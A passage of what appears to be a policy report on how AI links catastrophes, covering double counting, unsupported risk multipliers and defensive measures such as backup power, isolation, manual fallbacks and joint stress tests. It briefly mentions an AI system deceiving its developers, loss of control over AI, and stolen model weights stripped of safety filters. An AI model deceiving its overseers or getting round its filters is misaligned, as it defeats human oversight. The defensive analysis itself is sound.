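The simplest problem is double counting. In the trigger example, the team studying A may include the damage from cases of B that A triggers, and the team studying B may include the same damage. If both do, and losses simply add, their estimates sum to about 0.0240 units a year, 9 per cent above the true figure of 0.0220. If both leave the triggered cases out, the sum is 0.0200, 9 per cent too low. A reader who does not know what each team counted therefore cannot tell whether the sum is too high or too low. This is a practical problem for AI, since some of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues overlap.

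Adding separate death estimates can also overstate the total, because it counts some people twice. If one catastrophe kills 60 per cent of a population and a second kills 60 per cent of the survivors, together they kill 84 per cent, but adding the separate estimates of 60 per cent gives an impossible 120 per cent. The overlap is tiny for two disasters that each kill 1 per cent, so correcting for it matters only for the worst events.

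It matters most for extinction. If either A or B alone would end humanity, the chance of extinction is the chance of at least one, which the trigger leaves at 1.99 per cent. But if people could survive either one but not both, the chance of extinction is the chance of both, which the trigger makes 21 times higher. The wiki entry *compound existential risk* covers such combinations, in which the individual events need not be existential risks themselves. One of its examples is climate change, which could increase international tension and so set off an AI race.

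Assessors may also choose cautious figures, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend when a team cannot agree. If both teams double their estimates to be safe and the losses add, their combined total is 82 per cent too high. Even if a double disaster causes a loss of 10 units, the total is still about 12 per cent too high, so the caution more than makes up for the missing trigger. But the teams' figures would imply a double disaster in only 0.04 per cent of years, a fifth of the true rate. To match that rate through caution alone, each team would have to multiply its estimate by about 4.6, which would badly exaggerate its own hazard.

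Risk estimates are not necessarily cautious either. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low. *Dark Speculation* raises the opposite concern, that "hyperanxious" underwriters might inflate a risk so much that a regulator would delay or ban AI because of it. Some estimates are also too rough for small corrections to matter. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord meant his figures only to show the right order of magnitude. A 20 per cent error would be negligible in such figures, but a 21-fold error would not.

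The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes that coincide. If the hazards are linked as strongly as in the example, ordinary caution and double counting are unlikely to offset the underestimate. The argument is undecided for average losses, because modest overestimates can cancel the effect of omitting the links. It mostly fails for the chance of at least one catastrophe, unless the specialists have missed a cause altogether.

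### Published multipliers

Measuring how much AI strengthens the links between catastrophes would make the size of the error easier to judge. Some estimates circulate, but none appears to have a traceable derivation.

*Risk Cascade Pathways*, a wiki page, credits the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, with the finding that cascades amplify risks "by 2-10x". The page's source list includes an entry called "Systemic Risk Assessment", with no author, year or data. It is unclear whether the multiplier applies to the probability of a disaster or to the damage, and what the comparison was. Without those details the figure can't be interpreted, since the same link in the trigger example gives a ratio of 1, 1.2 or 21, depending on the question.

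The other numbers on the page have similar problems. The page gives a probability of between 1 and 45 per cent that a cascade runs to completion, but the 45 per cent figure applies only if an AI system has already learned to deceive its developers. The lower figures have no such condition, so they are not comparable with it. The page is also mostly about other dangers, such as a loss of control over AI or a concentration of power, so even a sound multiplier for those would reveal little about epidemics and blackouts.

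*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calculates that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would expose humanity to an extra 0.0001 per cent of natural existential risk, while reducing the risk from AI by about 1 per cent. The natural risk figure comes from Ord's estimate that all natural hazards together have a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. There are past cases to support estimates for asteroids and volcanoes, but none to support the figure for AI. The calculation also doesn't measure how often AI would make one hazard set off another, because it concerns how long people remain exposed to natural hazards.

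*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* presents a more general equation with a separate term for each pair of factors that might interact. The equation is meant only as an illustration, and its coefficients have no values. It still shows why a multiplier from one setting may not apply in another, because it follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as the result approaches its maximum.

Suppose this curve gave the probability of a catastrophe, two factors each multiplied its odds by ten, and the interaction term was zero. From a starting chance of 1 per cent, either factor alone would raise the probability to about 9 per cent, and both together would raise it to about 50 per cent. Adding the two separate increases to the starting chance would give only about 17 per cent, so the factors would seem to reinforce each other. Under the same rule but from a starting chance of 50 per cent, one factor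 would raise the probability to 91 per cent and both would raise it to 99 per cent, so the second factor would seem to add very little.

A better-founded multiplier could come from ordinary outages. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that policymakers ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether it will arrive in time. For shared AI services, researchers could compare pairs of organisations that use the same supplier with similar pairs that use different ones. If both organisations were out of action on one day in 10,000 when their suppliers differed, and on five days in 10,000 when they had the same supplier, sharing a supplier would make joint outages about five times as frequent.

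The researchers would also have to check how often each organisation failed on its own, because a popular supplier might be more reliable than its rivals. They would learn mainly about short interruptions, which are frequent enough to count. Long outages could be less closely linked if engineers can switch to another supplier within a day or two, or more closely linked if an event that disables one supplier for weeks tends to disable the others too.

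## Which measures keep one failure from becoming several?

A hospital can install a generator without knowing how often epidemics and blackouts coincide. Engineers understand how most such safeguards work, but few people have measured how much these safeguards reduce joint disasters. All of them also have drawbacks, and some create new links between the systems they protect.

The Federation of American Scientists bases its recommendations on the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Every safeguard has gaps, and a serious failure gets through only where the gaps in all the safeguards line up. Adding safeguards helps most when their gaps are independent, because a common cause can defeat several at once, as the flood did at the Arkema plant in Crosby.

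The recommendations consist of a foundation and five "pillars". The Federation classifies them by their effect on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but they can also be sorted by the link they would weaken.

| Recommendation | Measures that bear on links between hazards | Main problem they address |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: government capacity | Technical staff, experts on call for emergencies, warnings shared between governments | Overstretched response |
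| Pillar 1: testing and early warning | Tests based on specific paths to harm, monitoring after release | Common causes |
| Pillar 2: technical controls | Protection of model weights, limits on dangerous skills | Common causes |
| Pillar 3: rules for using AI | Less tight coupling, tested fallbacks, incident reports | Triggers |
| Pillar 4: advantage for defenders | Early access to new models, screening of DNA orders | Common causes, weakened barriers |
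| Pillar 5: resilience | Divided networks, backups, outbreak response, crisis exercises | Triggers, weakened barriers, overstretched response |

Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI is repeating this pattern, and urge governments and companies to adopt their remedies before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They draw these remedies from established practice for bringing digital technology into critical systems, and argue that the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. The case for acting early is strongest for things that are hard to add later, such as hand-operated valves, and weaker for spare parts, which a company can buy at any time.

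### Varied suppliers and separate safeguards

Organisations must know which AI they use before they can find out what they share. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026) reports that New York required 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI and how they govern them by 16 November. The state could search for common suppliers in these lists, though the lists will go out of date as utilities change models and vendors.

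Suppose 100 hospitals use one AI service, which fails on one day in 1,000. They all lose it about once every three years. If half of them switch to an equally reliable rival that fails independently, all 100 lose AI on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Each hospital still loses AI as often as before, and days when at least some hospitals lose it become about twice as common. But if a tenth of each service's failures come from a cloud provider that both use, all 100 hospitals lose AI on the same day about once every 27 years. Using two systems also costs a hospital group more money, because it has to train staff and test updates for both.

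Different models may still fail together if they receive the same bad data. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested eight AI set-ups on repairing corrupted records. When each set-up received its own version of the corruption, the average failure rate was 59.2 per cent, and all eight failed on 4.6 per cent of the records. When they all received the same version, the average was similar, at 59.9 per cent, but all eight failed on 7.0 per cent. If the failures had been independent, all eight would have failed on at most about 1.5 per cent of the records.

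These figures are tentative because the records were artificial and the study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. They still suggest that a water company with two AI models should also give each model its own sensors.

AI developers can also separate their safeguards. If different filters cover biology and hacking, a trick that defeats one may not defeat the other. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, which shows that a developer can treat at least one field separately. But anyone who steals a model's weights can try to remove all its filters, so the Federation of American Scientists wants developers to protect weights more strongly as a model's capabilities and potential for misuse increase.

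Screening DNA orders is a more independent safeguard, because it takes place at the supplier and still works if the model's filters fail. Tighter controls also hinder legitimate researchers. The Federation acknowledges that restricting access can delay beneficial uses, and recommends regularly reviewing whether each restriction is still necessary. It cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as existing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for AI developers. Incident reports could reveal a fault that affects many users, but they do not make the safeguards independent.

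### Slower or faster patching

Companies could spread out their patching to avoid a simultaneous rush, but this would leave some flaws open for longer. Microsoft's November 2026 update addressed 1,252 flaws, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). For each one, security teams had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that the fix would disrupt other software.

Suppose an untested patch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, a week of testing would prevent that outage, and a successful attack would do as much damage as the outage. The week of testing is then worthwhile only if attackers have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploiting the flaw in that time. A company should therefore patch immediately if attackers are already using a flaw, but can test first if the flaw is obscure and hard to reach.

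Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have signed an open letter calling for faster repair of high-risk flaws. Fixes for other flaws can still be tested more carefully. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) notes that the signatories committed no money. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that government and industry set priorities together, and that Congress help pay for the work of open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities. But if shared priorities lead everyone to install the same fix on the same day, a faulty fix will disable them all.

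### Backup power, isolation and manual control

Backup power keeps a blackout from triggering other failures. Korkali and colleagues recommend it for critical equipment, including traffic signals on important roads, and note that most modern communications systems for controlling power grids already have batteries. A single generator kept two of Fukushima's reactors supplied with power. But a generator needs fuel and maintenance, and it has to survive whatever cut the main supply. Switching to backup power can also destabilise the grid, as it did in July 2024 when many American data centres switched at once.

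Isolating critical controls limits how far an intruder or a faulty program can reach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2024 that connecting infrastructure controls to networks allowed remote operation but also opened new routes for attack. If Ireland's health service had divided its network into sections that staff could seal off, it might have kept its infectious disease database running during the cyberattack.

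Isolation slows monitoring and repair, because engineers may have to travel to each site. It can also remove links that help stop a cascade, such as those that let a control centre see an overload. One compromise is to let measurements out of a plant but block commands from outside. The OT Cyber Coalition wants both AI-based defences for industrial equipment and better basic security. These aims can conflict if the defensive AI requires a new connection to the controls it protects.

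Manual operation lets people keep working when a system fails. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tested fallbacks for high-risk uses of AI, and warns that a person nominally in charge may only be a "rubber stamp". Operators need enough time, information, authority and training to overrule the AI.

The skills needed to work by hand fade without practice, as the Irish health service found when its staff had to use paper records. A plant that ran without AI for one day every three months would lose the benefits of AI on only about 1 per cent of days, but it would have to employ enough people to do the work manually.

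Some organisations already have to plan for such failures. In *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice*, Strelczuk writes that the EU's AI Act, its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and its DORA regulation for financial firms are broadly consistent with guidance from the American standards body NIST. Strelczuk argues that continuity teams, who plan how an organisation keeps working during a disruption, can govern AI with controls they already trust.

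### Checks before automated action

A check can stop an automated system from spreading a fault. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a program that updated firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware. The program updated one zone of machines at a time and monitored the share that restarted badly. After six days, that share passed a safety limit in one zone, so the program stopped and alerted a person.

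It was a false alarm, because the machines had frozen before the update reached them and the restart only made this visible. Vashishtha's team changed the check to ignore machines that were already unhealthy, and the update finished nine days later. The case shows that a staged update can stop itself before a suspected fault reaches every machine. The drawback is delay. If the update had repaired a security flaw, the last machines would have stayed vulnerable for about two weeks.

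Checking AI with more AI may not correct its mistakes. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compares six ways to check the output of language models. Voting and self-correction held back doubtful records but did not restore accuracy, while checks based on fixed rules did better than paid models. At a waterworks, holding back a doubtful command could prevent an accident, but somebody would still have to decide what to do instead. A fixed rule against closing two valves at the same time would block that dangerous command, however plausible the AI's reasons for it.

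Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy", in which AI acts without human approval only within set limits. Engineers have to choose these limits carefully, because waiting for approval can also be dangerous. In the Italian blackout of 2003, for example, the last lines failed too fast for anyone to approve each step of a response.

### Stocks and staff that survive the first failure

A stock of drugs or fuel protects against a second failure only if people can use it without the system that has failed. Vaccines in a warehouse are of little use if the only record of their location is on a disabled network. Stocks also have to last until the system is restored, which could take months after a cyberattack like the one in Ireland.

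The best evidence for independent ways of working comes from the Irish services that still used paper and the power companies that kept spare control-room crews during COVID-19. These measures are expensive because stocks expire and spare staff need wages.

Organisations also need people to deal with the work that piles up. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a non-binding research paper, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. Ireland's backlog of COVID-19 cases was this kind of work.

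The Federation of American Scientists recommends disease surveillance, drugs and vaccines, and outbreak response plans, which would be useful even if AI never helped anyone start an epidemic. It also warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate preventable dangers. For example, a hospital that recovers well from cyberattacks would still benefit from preventing them.

### Preparing for simultaneous emergencies

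Emergency services can save money by sharing crews, as long as their emergencies don't happen at the same time. The Federation proposes a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearances and contracts, so that the government can get their help sooner. But two crises at once could still require the same experts. After 1999, the Tüpraş refinery instead prepared for four fires at once, which meant paying for equipment it would seldom use.

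Joint exercises can reveal such shortages in advance. The Federation wants governments to practise for AI-enabled computer worms, weapons of mass destruction, military escalation and loss of control over AI. The exercises should identify who makes each decision, what the law allows, whom to contact and what equipment is missing. The Federation also recommends wargames to study how crises spread between domains. A government that practises for all four emergencies separately could miss that its plans rely on the same people.

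The companies that run infrastructure have begun to organise around this problem. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reports that the new Alliance for Critical Infrastructure mainly aims to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis. The role of AI suppliers in such planning is less settled. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the United States does not formally designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that would bring more coordination with government.

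### A stress test for two hazards

In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, a co-author of the Carnegie paper, calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to ensure that one failed component does not cause wider outages. In a study of British insurers, Hillier, Perkins and colleagues compared losses with and without the link between wind and floods. An emergency exercise could make a similar comparison across domains by running two crises separately and then together.

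Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 1,000 patients and normally have 800. An epidemic adds 300. The hospitals share an AI service that schedules staff and reads scans, and without it they can treat 150 fewer patients. The organisers test the current plans and two improvements. Practised manual procedures would cut the capacity lost in an outage from 150 patients to 50, while extra beds and staff would add room for 100 patients at all times. The table shows how many patients the hospitals could not treat.

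| Emergency | Current plans | With manual procedures | With extra beds and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epidemic | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 250 | 150 | 150 |

When both emergencies happen together, 250 patients go without treatment, 150 more than the total from separate tests. The manual procedures then help as many people as the extra beds and staff do, and might cost much less. Neither the harm from the outage nor the benefit of the manual procedures shows up when the emergencies are tested separately.

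The organisers should not tell participants at the start whether the outage is a fault or an attack, or which supplier the failed services share. Hospitals, the grid operator and the AI company should receive only the information they would have in a real emergency. The exercise should also continue into the recovery, when staff have to clear the backlog.

Such a test estimates the extra harm when two hazards coincide, but not how often they do. A tabletop exercise can also miss any link its organisers have not thought of. Switching off a real service for an hour would reveal more, but a hospital would first need to be sure that its manual procedures could keep patients safe.
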